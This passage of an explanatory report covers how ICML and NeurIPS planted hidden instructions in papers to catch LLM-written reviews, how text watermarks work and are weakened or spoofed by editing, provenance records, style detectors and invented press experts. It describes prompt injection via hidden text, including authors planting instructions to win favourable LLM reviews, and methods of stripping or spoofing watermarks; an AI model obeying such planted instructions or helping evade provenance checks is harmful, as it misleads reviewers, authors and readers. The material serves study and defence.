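The Bonferroni correction, the standard statistical correction for many tests, would have been useless here. It divides the permitted error equally among the reviews, so with a 5% limit and 10,022 reviews, each review could have at most about a one in 200,000 chance of a false flag. With a list of 109,989 citations, that chance cannot be lower than one in 109,989, so the software could never have flagged anything.

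ICML's use of pairs gave it a far longer list. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false flag among the reviews under the ban at 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This figure is plausible. If each of the 53,000 reviews happened to contain eight phrases from the list, each would contain 28 pairs, and

53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.45 billion ≈ 0.0001.

The calculation assumes that reviewers did not know their phrases. A reviewer who noticed the hidden text and complained about it in the review could quote both phrases without having used an LLM, so someone at ICML read every flagged review to rule this out.

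### What ICML found and did

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban, and the organisers deleted those reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the conference's pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

The heaviest penalty was rejection of the reviewers' own papers. ICML requires every submission to nominate a reciprocal reviewer, usually one of its authors, so that people who ask for reviews also write some. If that reviewer broke the ban, the organisers rejected the submission without considering its merits. They rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that all 506 flagged reviewers were reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March. The rejected papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers, and the other 108 flagged reviewers were not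 reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

Co-authors lost their papers too, even if they didn't know what the reviewer had done. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that this could happen. The rule gives colleagues a reason to monitor one another, but a doctoral student may have little influence over how a senior co-author writes reviews.

The removals also created work for some area chairs, who had to find replacement reviewers late in the process. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. One area chair, leimao, reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that one of these was among their assigned papers.

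### How much LLM use the check missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues write that the check may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and copies its answer. In their tests, most LLMs followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but not always. The check was also public for almost the whole review period, so some reviewers would have known to be careful.

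After the review process ended, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and chairs anonymously and received 1,486 usable responses. They also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, the AI-text detector that wrongly attributed most of Rob Archer's article to AI. The Pangram figures below come from 500 reviews under each policy, all written by reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to that policy.

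| Sign of LLM use | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review contained both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewer reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram classified the review as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The first row counts reviews and the second counts reviewers, so they are not directly comparable. If reviewers under both policies wrote similar numbers of reviews, roughly 10,000 people reviewed under the ban, and the check caught 506 of them, or about 5%. More than four times that share admitted to using an LLM, even though the survey excluded the people who had been caught.

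LLMs that ignored the hidden instructions explain little of this gap. If LLMs ignored them one time in five, the corrected share of reviews would be 1.9% instead of 1.5%. Most of the difference must come from uses that don't put the requested phrases in the review, such as asking an LLM to explain a proof. These uses break the ban, but the advice still comes from the reviewer. The survey therefore doesn't show that LLMs wrote 22.5% of the reviews.

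Pangram's figures need similar caution because, in research that Kim and colleagues cite, detectors often classified human reviews as LLM-written after an LLM had polished them. The survey is also limited, since fewer than one in ten eligible people took part. Still, the phrases, the survey and Pangram's figures all suggest that many authors who had insisted on human reviewers received reviews containing some LLM-written text.

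Reviewers also broke the permissive policy. Of those under it, 36.5% reported at least one prohibited use of an LLM, often because of their workload or because they were unsure what was allowed. The phrases turned up in nearly 1,000 reviews under this policy, and the organisers took no action. The phrases were weaker evidence of wrongdoing here, since reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text. But the area chairs and authors who read those reviews could not tell whether the LLM had supplied the wording or the judgement.

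### Whether the flagged reviews were worse

Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The phrases show only that an LLM had processed the paper and that some of its output had ended up in the review. The reviewer might have read the paper closely, formed an opinion and used an LLM to write it up, or might not have read the paper at all.

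ICML also ran an experiment on its two policies. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the ban. Those papers received an average score of 3.31, and the conference accepted 27.0% of them, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the rest. Chance could easily explain both differences. Reviews of the papers left under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated those reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

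Another comparison covered 940 papers that had reviews from people randomly assigned to each policy. Scores were again almost identical, and this time the area chairs' ratings were too.

These results suggest that allowing limited LLM use did little harm to ICML's decisions. They don't show that an LLM reviews as well as a person, because the experiment compared policies that many people broke. If LLM-written reviews were much worse but made up a small share of reviews under both policies, the averages could still be the same. The area chairs' ratings measure trust, and a fluent review might earn a high rating without being accurate.

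Other evidence on quality is mixed. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2024 conference in which AI-assisted reviews tended to recommend higher scores. Reviewers there chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been more generous anyway. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error researchers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4 found some of the planted errors. Today's LLMs are far better than GPT-4. A conference may want human reviewers for reasons such as confidentiality and responsibility, but it can't assume they will catch more mistakes than LLMs.

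### The NeurIPS reviewer who blamed the authors

Later in 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers. Its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any LLM that the conference has not approved, because authors submit them in confidence. NeurIPS also planned an experiment, for reviewers and authors who consented, with an LLM built into its reviewing site. The experiment would record everything the reviewer and the LLM wrote. Unlike ICML's phrases, this record could show whether the reviewer or the LLM had supplied a criticism.

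The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found hidden instructions in the first of eight papers he had to review. He assumed that its authors had put them there and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them online.

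His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from LLMs. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such instructions have appeared in published papers. NeurIPS and ICML both prohibit this, and ICML can penalise it by rejecting every paper by the same authors, including authors who knew nothing about the instructions.

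The organisers, who passed the paper on to reviewers, had added hidden instructions to it. Auer was not told about the change, so he attributed the instructions to the paper's authors. A check meant to reveal who or what had written the reviews therefore misled him about who had written part of the paper. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without ever learning who wrote the instructions.

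The NeurIPS committee said it replied to every reviewer who reported the hidden text and told them not to penalise the paper. This protects authors only if the reviewer reports the text. ICML had given its reviewers clearer instructions beforehand, telling them to report any suspected prompt injection and review the rest of the paper as normal. On 14 February, two days after reviewing began, ICML added that it would not penalise papers for hidden text meant only to detect LLM use.

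The reported NeurIPS phrases might also cause false alarms. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example, which many people might write unaided. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said she saw the same instructions in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. If NeurIPS used the same phrases throughout, it could not rely on the random draw that protected ICML's reviewers. It would have to assume how often people write those phrases together, which is the kind of assumption Rao and colleagues wanted to avoid. NeurIPS may have had other safeguards, but the committee declined to discuss details because doing so would make the check less effective.

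### Whether covert checks damage trust

Auer objects to the practice even when nobody makes a mistake. He wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Reviewers are unpaid, and a conference that treats them as suspects may find fewer people willing to help. He would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it. Atito calls hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers are blamed too much because they are the most visible part of the system. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, which supports her point about workload.

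Nihar Shah, who led the ICML check and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. He said people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort. Because Shah ran the check, the support he heard is weak evidence of what most reviewers think. In their post, Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to trust, but they mean authors and reviewers trusting one another to follow agreed rules.

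The ICML organisers have a stronger case than Auer allows. Almost all the reviewers under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept it, and each had confirmed in writing that they followed it. Authors had made decisions based on that promise. Without a check, reviewers who kept their word would have had to work harder than those who didn't, and authors would have had no protection.

His objection is stronger against secrecy. NeurIPS argued that openness would weaken its check, but ICML's check was publicly known for most of the review period and still caught 506 people. A conference could announce that it may add hidden text to papers while keeping the wording secret. This would probably still catch some careless reviewers, and reviewers like Auer would have less reason to blame the authors.

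For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) set no traps and used AI-text detectors only to decide which reviews to examine more closely. Area chairs then judged those reviews, and ICLR asked authors to send in evidence such as invented references or false claims. This approach penalises bad advice rather than the use of an LLM, and a reviewer can answer an accusation by defending the review. However, an LLM-written review with sound references and no obvious mistakes would probably pass, even if the reviewer had never read the paper.

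## Text watermarks and provenance records

ICML could detect LLM-written reviews because its organisers controlled the papers that reviewers gave to the LLMs. A patient has no such control over her doctor's software, but the company that runs the LLM can watermark its text with a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can recognise. Companies and clinics can also keep a provenance record, which states who or what made a text and how. Several large AI companies began watermarking their text in 2026, mainly to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

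### How a watermark gets into a text

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. Most readers wouldn't care which of the two likely words they got, so the software can use the choice to leave a pattern.

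*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known way of doing this. Before the LLM draws each token, the software combines the preceding token or tokens with a secret key, a long number that the company keeps to itself. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone with the same key and preceding tokens can reproduce it. The software then slightly raises the probability of every green token. If "grey" is green after "cold and", it becomes more likely there. It may be red after other words, so the text doesn't fill up with "grey".

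A stricter version bans red tokens altogether. If "the" and "a" are both on the red list, the LLM cannot use either word, even where the sentence needs an article, as Puccetti (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. The softer version allows red tokens when nothing else fits.

To detect the watermark, software needs the text, the key and the LLM's way of dividing text into tokens, but not the LLM. It recreates the lists at every position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the key uses green tokens about as often as chance would predict, whatever her style. The detector therefore calculates

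z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

T is the number of tokens the detector counts, G is how many of them are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation of the green count, or roughly how much it varies by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds γT.

Puccetti shows two LLM continuations of a passage about a turtle, with half the vocabulary designated green. The unwatermarked continuation has 51 green tokens out of 91 (z = 1.15), and the watermarked one has 72 out of 100 (z = 4.4). With a threshold of 4, the detector reports a watermark only in the second. About one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts would reach that threshold by chance.

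That figure depends on an assumption stated in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), that tokens turn green or red independently, like separate coin tosses. Repeated text violates this assumption. If a clinic's standard warning happens to contain many green tokens and appears ten times in a document, a detector that doesn't account for repetition counts the same coincidence ten times.

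### Why short and edited texts escape detection

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and an LLM writes a watermarked reply of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. An unmarked reply would contain about 100 green tokens, but this one contains 130. The doctor then rewrites half of it. The half he keeps has 65 green tokens and his own half has about 50, for a total of 115. The table compares both versions with a 50-token message that has the same share of green tokens as the original reply.

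| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (G) | z | Detected at a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM's reply | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Reply with half the text replaced | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | No |
| Short message | 50 | 32.5 on average | 2.1 | No |

When 65% of a text's T tokens are green, z equals 0.3 × √T, so the text needs about 178 tokens for z to reach 4. After the doctor's rewriting, 57.5% are green and z equals 0.15 × √T, so the text would need about 711 tokens, four times as many.

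Scattered changes weaken the watermark more than this. The lists depend on the preceding tokens, so a new word also changes the lists for the tokens that follow it. This hardly matters if the doctor replaces one solid block of text. But if the lists depend on one preceding token and he replaces every second token, each token he keeps follows a new one, so G falls to about 100 and z to about zero, even though half the LLM's words remain.

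Long texts can withstand much more editing. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* considers 1,000 tokens written under the strict rule, so all are green. An attacker replaces 200, and in the worst case neither the replacement nor the token after it is green. That leaves 600 green tokens and a z of 6.3, far above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the edited reply and the short message, but it would also flag about 230 of every 10,000 messages that people wrote themselves, compared with an expected 0.3 at a threshold of 4.

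Tests of textGrain, a commercial watermark that OpenAI introduced in October 2026, show the same weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector, when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's interview with textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, reports that replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

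### SynthID-Text and the watermarks in use in 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text holds a small tournament among tokens that the LLM has already proposed, instead of raising the probability of half the vocabulary. In Puccetti's example, the LLM first draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a very likely token may take several of the eight places. The software then uses the key and the preceding tokens to make three pairs of green and red lists. It uses the first pair to cut the eight candidates to four, the second to cut them to two, and the third to pick the winner. A detector that has the key checks whether the tokens in a text are on the green lists unusually often.

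The tournament seldom selects an odd word, because odd words are seldom candidates. Anthropic's example is "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast". The tournament also has no effect when all the candidates are the same. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the LLM will almost always generate "Mathematica", so the word carries no watermark. Medical advice contains many similarly predictable words, including drug names and doses.

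The tournament can also leave the LLM's probabilities unchanged on average. In Li's example, "warm" and "cold" are equally likely in a sentence about the weather. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average is still 50%. Only someone with the company's key can see which way each choice leaned. Nature Asia describes two modes of SynthID-Text, one that preserves quality in this way and one that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark. Google compared about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality in the first mode.

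Gemini uses SynthID-Text, and Anthropic has used a version of it since August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists most of the company's current models as watermarked worldwide. OpenAI chose its own method and planned to mark eligible ChatGPT text only in the European Union, though businesses that build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere. GeekWire reports that 82 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the part of a European code of practice that covers marking.

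The patient who receives the ibuprofen message cannot check it for any of these watermarks. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, and OpenAI limits its own to approved researchers and expert groups. Google's public detector, described in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026), is for images and videos. Each company has its own key, so a journalist with access to Anthropic's detector cannot use it to check whether text came from ChatGPT.

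Without the key, even a specialist has trouble telling whether an LLM is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks an LLM to copy a sentence containing a row of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If there is a watermark, the same digits should push the choice in the same direction each time. The test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations.

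A redesigned test found such a push on Fable but not on two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But 44% of the requests to Fable ended in refusals, which were more common for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. An unmarked model from another company also showed a shift as large as Fable's. When Anthropic later watermarked the two comparison models, one of them developed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own statements about what it marks.

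### What happens to a watermark when people pass advice on

A text watermark is in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting, but not most of the other things people do with advice.

If the doctor himself summarises the LLM's 200-token reply in two sentences, the summary will contain almost none of the LLM's token choices. If he asks an LLM to summarise a text, the summary will carry that LLM's watermark, even if he wrote the text himself.

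Translation can make a watermark misleading about who gave the advice. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries its watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a doctor writes advice in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the patient gets a marked text even though the advice is the doctor's. The patient gets an unmarked text if Claude drafts the advice in English and a human interpreter translates it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that people write and Claude only translates or tidies up.

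Merging watermarked text with other text dilutes the watermark. If a consultant pastes the 200-token reply into a report with 600 tokens of her own, the report has about 430 green tokens out of 800, and z is again only 2.1. A detector that examined the pasted passage separately would still get 4.2. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), at Meta, built a watermark called TextSeal, whose detector searches for marked stretches in documents of mixed authorship. Such a detector could show which paragraphs of the consultant's report to ask about. Searching many stretches gives more chances for a false alarm, so the detector needs a stricter threshold for each.

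If someone reads a chatbot's text aloud word for word, as the student with the earpiece did in Corti and Gillespie's experiment, any watermark in the wording remains. A detector could in principle find it in an exact and fairly long transcript. But people usually rephrase, and the patient who tells her husband "the doctor says no ibuprofen" passes on far too few words for detection. Google also makes an audio watermark, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), but it is embedded in the sound an AI system generates, so it is lost when a person speaks the words.

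### What a missing or detected watermark proves

A text without a detectable watermark may come from a person, an older LLM, an unwatermarked one, or a watermarked one whose text someone has shortened or reworded. Puccetti adds that some developers publish their models for anyone to download and retrain, which makes it harder to ensure that the output stays watermarked.

Going by the figures for textGrain, a missing watermark may reveal little if a text has been edited. Suppose there are 100 texts by people and 100 by a watermarked LLM, each 400 tokens long, and someone has replaced a quarter of the words in the LLM's texts with synonyms. The detector finds 17 of the LLM's texts and wrongly flags one of the human texts. Of the remaining 182 texts, 83 came from the LLM. That is about 46%, compared with 50% before the test, so the reader learns almost nothing from the missing watermark. If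 nobody had edited the LLM's texts and the detector had found 95 of them, only 5 of the remaining 104 texts would have come from the LLM.

A detected watermark is good evidence that an LLM chose many of the words. Anthropic warns that the watermark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. The law firm Holland & Hart points out in *Claude Leaves a Mark* that a watermark in a court filing does not establish who did the research or exercised legal judgement.

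A watermark does not show whether anyone reviewed the text. It stays intact if a physician reads an AI draft closely and sends it unchanged, but it may be lost if the physician only rewrites the draft to sound friendlier.

A relayer can also reverse the advice while leaving the watermark detectable. Suppose the 200-token reply tells the patient that she should not take ibuprofen, and someone deletes "not". If the lists depend on one preceding token, the deletion removes at most two green tokens, leaving at least 128 out of 199. z is then at least 4.04, still above the threshold, so a detector would attribute the dangerous sentence to the LLM. Puccetti calls this a spoofing attack. Making watermarks hard to remove has this side effect because a watermark that survives innocent edits can also survive malicious ones.

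Some researchers have designed watermarks that encode a longer message, which could include an account number. Anthropic's watermark does not identify the user. Even a watermark that did would identify only whoever requested the text, which in a hospital might be a piece of software.

### Signed records of where a file came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Camera makers and photo-editing companies use it, and Anthropic and OpenAI attach such records to images. A C2PA record might state which program created a file, when, and what later programs did to it.

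The signature protects both the file and the statements about its history. The software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then combines the fingerprint with the statements and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed and that nothing has changed since. Unlike watermark detection, this check doesn't rely on statistics.

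The signer is normally the company whose software or device made the file, not the person who used it. Anthropic's signature on an image confirms that Claude made or processed it. A hospital could also sign a letter and include a statement that a particular doctor approved it. The signature would prove that the hospital made this statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the doctor read the letter.

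The record is attached to the file, not to its text. If the doctor copies two paragraphs from a signed PDF into an email, the recipient gets them without the signature, dates or history. Anthropic notes that people can also lose the record by taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or saving it again. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* describes a trade-off for images, where the signed record gives more context but a watermark may survive more changes.

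Using both a watermark and a signed provenance record is better than using either alone, but Puccetti points out that an attacker can still remove the record and then edit the text while leaving the watermark detectable. The reader would find a watermark but no record, just as she would if an honest colleague had pasted the text into an email.

### Edit logs

An edit log is a record that writing software keeps of each draft and change, with the time and the user's account. For the ibuprofen message it might contain these entries:

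| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | LLM produces a draft of 150 words |
| 14:05:31 | Doctor opens the draft |
| 14:05:38 | Doctor changes one word |
| 14:05:41 | Doctor sends the message |

An investigator could learn from this log that the LLM wrote the draft, which word was changed and whose account approved the text. The doctor had the draft open for ten seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, its 150 words would take nearly 40 seconds to read, so he probably didn't read all of it. Such a log could help to show whether a message qualified for California's human-review exemption.

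A long interval would be weaker evidence, since the doctor might have left the draft open while he took a phone call. A log also covers only what happens inside one program. If an intern asks ChatGPT a question in another window and types out the answer, the log records only the intern's typing.

The organisation that runs the software can usually change its log, which is a problem if that organisation is under suspicion. One safeguard is for each entry to include a fingerprint of the previous one, and for an outside party to sign the latest entry regularly. If someone later rewrote an old entry, the fingerprints or signatures would no longer match. A drawback of detailed logs is that they contain confidential drafts and let employers monitor staff minute by minute.

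For Deloitte's report, the order of the entries in a log could have shown whether consultants wrote claims before asking the LLM for sources.

### Detectors that guess from style

Pangram and similar detectors work without a key or any cooperation from AI companies. Their developers train them on texts by people and by LLMs to detect patterns that are more common in one than the other. Readers already recognize some of these patterns. Anthropic mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y".

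The chance that a watermark detector wrongly flags a human text follows from how its key works. A style detector has no comparable guarantee, as Fairoze, Garg and Jha point out. Its developers can measure its errors on a set of texts, but the error rate may be quite different for other writers, subjects or LLMs. Fairoze and colleagues also expect style detectors to get worse as LLMs improve, because developers design LLMs to produce realistic text. This is not certain, since developers also train LLMs to please users, and a writing habit that pleases users can remain easy to spot.

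The ICML results show how hard it is to establish a detector's error rate in practice, because nobody knows which reviewers used an LLM. Under the ban, Pangram flagged 51.8% of the sampled reviews, but only 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers admitted using one. If 22.5% of all reviews had been written with an LLM and Pangram had flagged every one of them, it would also have flagged about 38% of the other reviews. If many reviewers had concealed their use, the false positive rate could be close to zero.

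If ICML had punished people based on the style detector Pangram, it might have penalised thousands, including some who had written every word of their reviews. Applied to all the reviews under the ban, Pangram's figure of 51.8% is about 27,000 reviews, compared with the 795 that ICML deleted.

False accusations can outnumber correct ones when few of the tested texts came from an LLM. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which 20 came from an LLM. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would identify 18 correctly and accuse about 20 honest students.

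A student accused of using AI has the difficult task of proving that she did not. The columnist Rob Archer could say that he wrote his article himself, but he could not point to an error in Pangram's reasoning the way an author can point to an invented reference. Dated drafts help, and an edit log kept for other reasons may be an honest writer's best defence. Someone who wrote by hand or in a program without a log has less evidence.

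A watermark check can harm people even when its result is correct. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI, when considering an earlier watermark, worried it could unfairly affect people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a non-native language. The ideas in such a text may be entirely theirs. Li says a watermark should serve only as a lead for further checks, and this caution applies even more to guesses based on style.

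### Which method answers which question

Someone investigating a piece of advice may want to know whether AI was involved, who approved the text, or how it changed. The four methods help answer different questions.

| Method | Was AI used? | Who approved the text? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Probably, if detected; unclear if not | No information | At most, which stretches are marked |
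| Signed record (C2PA) | Yes, if a program recorded it and the record is still attached | Only if the signer included a name | Any later change to the file, and edits that programs recorded |
| Edit log | Yes, for AI connected to the same program | The account that approved or sent it | Every change made in that program |
| Style detector | A guess | No information | No information |

For sensitive texts such as medical documents, Puccetti recommends signed records. He also proposes a public service where anyone could submit a text. The service would first look for a signed record and, if there was none, send the text to each participating company's detector. The patient would then not have to guess which company's LLM her clinic uses. To find out whether her doctor had read the message before it was sent, she would still need the clinic to keep a log and let her see it.

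## Invented experts in the press and in expert networks

In 2025 and 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade magazine about journalism, found dozens of widely quoted experts who apparently did not exist. Watermarks, signed records and edit logs can help show how somebody made a text, but newspaper readers can rarely use them to find out whether a quoted expert exists.

### From a marketing agency to a reader

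The process usually starts with a company that wants to rank higher in Google's search results. Links from newspapers help, so the company, or a marketing agency it hires, offers reporters free expert comment in the hope of a mention and a link. If the company has no expert, it can invent one by making up a name and job title, generating a portrait and putting a profile on its website. An LLM can then write comments on any subject in seconds.

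The agency reaches reporters through journalist-request platforms such as ResponseSource and Qwoted, where reporters post questions and publicists reply with quotes. In *Virtual reality*, Waugh (2025) describes one publicist who gives neither a surname nor an agency. Within an hour of a request from Laura Purkess, consumer features editor at The Sun, the publicist often sends her three or more finished comments, apparently written by AI, on almost any subject. If a reporter pastes one into an article, readers see advice from a named specialist, and most assume that a human wrote it.

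The agency, the platform and the reporter are all relayers, and the signatory is invented. Some relayers may be invented too. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Movchan Agency pitched stories through made-up publicists. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation into whether four freelance journalists who promoted cryptocurrencies in Forbes, HuffPost and elsewhere were real.

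Much of the advice, such as which colour to paint a nursery, is harmless, but some could hurt people. Rob Waugh, who led Press Gazette's investigations, says in NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* that experts linked to the home-improvement website MyJobQuote have advised readers on gas safety. The Daily Express quoted a supposed London GP called Charlotte Cremers on the dangers of earplugs. Byline Times, another news outlet, could not find her on the general medical register.

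### How Press Gazette decides that an expert is probably invented

Desk research cannot prove that a person does not exist, so Waugh and his colleagues collect several kinds of evidence. They search for the expert on professional registers and social media, and check whether there is a way to book the expert's services. They run the portrait through Identifai, which estimates whether an image is AI-generated, and the comments through Pangram, which does the same for text. Then they ask the expert and the company for proof.

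The strongest evidence is an admission, which Waugh got from the writing service Academized. It said that the name and photo of its "biochemist and science educator", Rebecca Leigh, were not real, but that a real writer was behind them. Waugh had earlier asked "Rebecca" for a picture of herself with a hand in front of her face, which image generators could not easily produce at the time, and she stopped replying. This test would be much weaker today because image generators have improved.

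Absence from a register is strong evidence against a supposed GP, because doctors must be registered to practise in Britain. It is weaker evidence against someone who claims to be a psychologist, because British law does not protect that title on its own. One such case was Barbara Santini, whom many British newspapers and magazines quoted as a psychologist and whose main online presence was on a sex-toy company's website. Waugh could not find her on any professional register, and she did not respond to an emailed request for proof of her identity. When Press Gazette's editor, Dominic Ponsford, asked for her credentials over WhatsApp, someone using her name replied with legal threats. In April 2025 Waugh therefore made no claim about whether she was real. By June, in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (2025), he wrote that she did not exist and that a publicist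 working for the websites had duped publishers into quoting her.

Waugh's *Named* (January 2026) listed more than 50 apparently non-existent experts who had together appeared more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. The list left out real people who lacked the knowledge they claimed. Press Gazette invited objections from anyone who thought it had listed them unfairly.

The following month, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) reported on 250 articles from late 2024 and 2025, 50 from each of five British newspapers. In 24 of the articles, or 9.6%, the researchers classed the expert as non-existent, impossible to trace or unnamed. They chose newspapers that had published fake experts before and searched for phrases common in publicity material, such as "expert warns", so the figure is not an estimate of how common fake experts are across the British press.

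NeoMam, the marketing agency that helped with the research, reports a much higher figure, 33%, for what appears to be the same or a similar sample. The share was 46% in home and gardening sections and 15% in finance. NeoMam counted experts as untraceable even when it had found them, if their online presence showed no evidence of the claimed expertise. Its headline statement that a third "cannot be verified to exist" is misleading, because some of that third do exist.

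The smaller count has changed too. A day after publication, van Bokhoven (2026), writing for a communications agency, gave it as 27, while Press Gazette's updated article gives 24. Press Gazette removed one expert from its list of questionable experts after a complaint. She commented for a dating website, and a newspaper had illustrated her advice with a photo that two pornographic actresses also used. The website said that it had not supplied the photo and that she had 14 years of experience in the industry, so a false portrait can accompany a real person's advice.

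### The art therapist from Cyprus

Waugh (2026) reports in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" appeared in the media more than 30 times within a few months. As the "expert in residence" of Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits, she gave Tom's Guide advice on sunlight and Forbes advice on home offices.

| Claim about her | How well the evidence supports it |
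|---|---|
| Well-known outlets quoted her | Established, since the articles are public |
| She gave Qwoted false details | Reported as fact, and Qwoted removed her |
| She practises as an art therapist | Unsupported, since Waugh found no sign of a practice online |
| AI generated her photo and much of her output | Likely, based on Press Gazette's analysis |
| She does not exist | Likely, since Waugh could not verify her identity and she did not answer him |

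Waugh presents her as AI-generated in his headline, but in the article he writes only that analysis "suggests" this about her photo and much of her output. A real employee might have written the comments under a false name, with or without an LLM. A reader who took the advice on sunlight would still have been misled about her qualifications, even if all of it was correct.

### Three deceptions and the checks that catch them

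Sometimes a real expert sends a reporter a comment that an AI wrote. Publicists wrote comments for experts long before LLMs existed, and if the expert reads the comment and agrees with it, the advice is arguably still hers. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, says some reporters have told him they don't mind. But Shelby Bridges, also of Qwoted, describes business owners who hand their accounts to an assistant, who uses ChatGPT to answer reporters' questions. The assistant may not understand the subject, and the owner may never see the answer.

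In other cases, a real person lacks the claimed expertise. Waugh and Ponsford found a carpet company's e-commerce expert giving advice on pest control, and a gut-health expert who appeared to be a businessman with an online shop. *The rise of fake experts is undermining trust in media* (Influence, 2026) defines an expert as someone with relevant qualifications or extensive experience, as well as accountability, none of which can be verified with a passport.

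The third deception is an invented person, though the advice may still come from people who know the subject. Global Work and Travel admitted that its travel writer, Jessie Chambers, was not real, but said that her comments reflected its staff's experience and that it reviewed them before publication.

| Deception | Identity check | AI-text detector | Credentials and live questions |
|---|---|---|---|
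| Real expert, AI's words | Misses it | May catch it | Credentials are genuine, but questions can show whether she knows and accepts what she sent |
| Real person without the expertise | Misses it | Catches it only if AI wrote the words | Can catch it |
| Invented person | Can catch it, unless the fake documents and face are good enough | Catches it only if AI wrote the words | Can catch it, for example if a supposed doctor is on no register |

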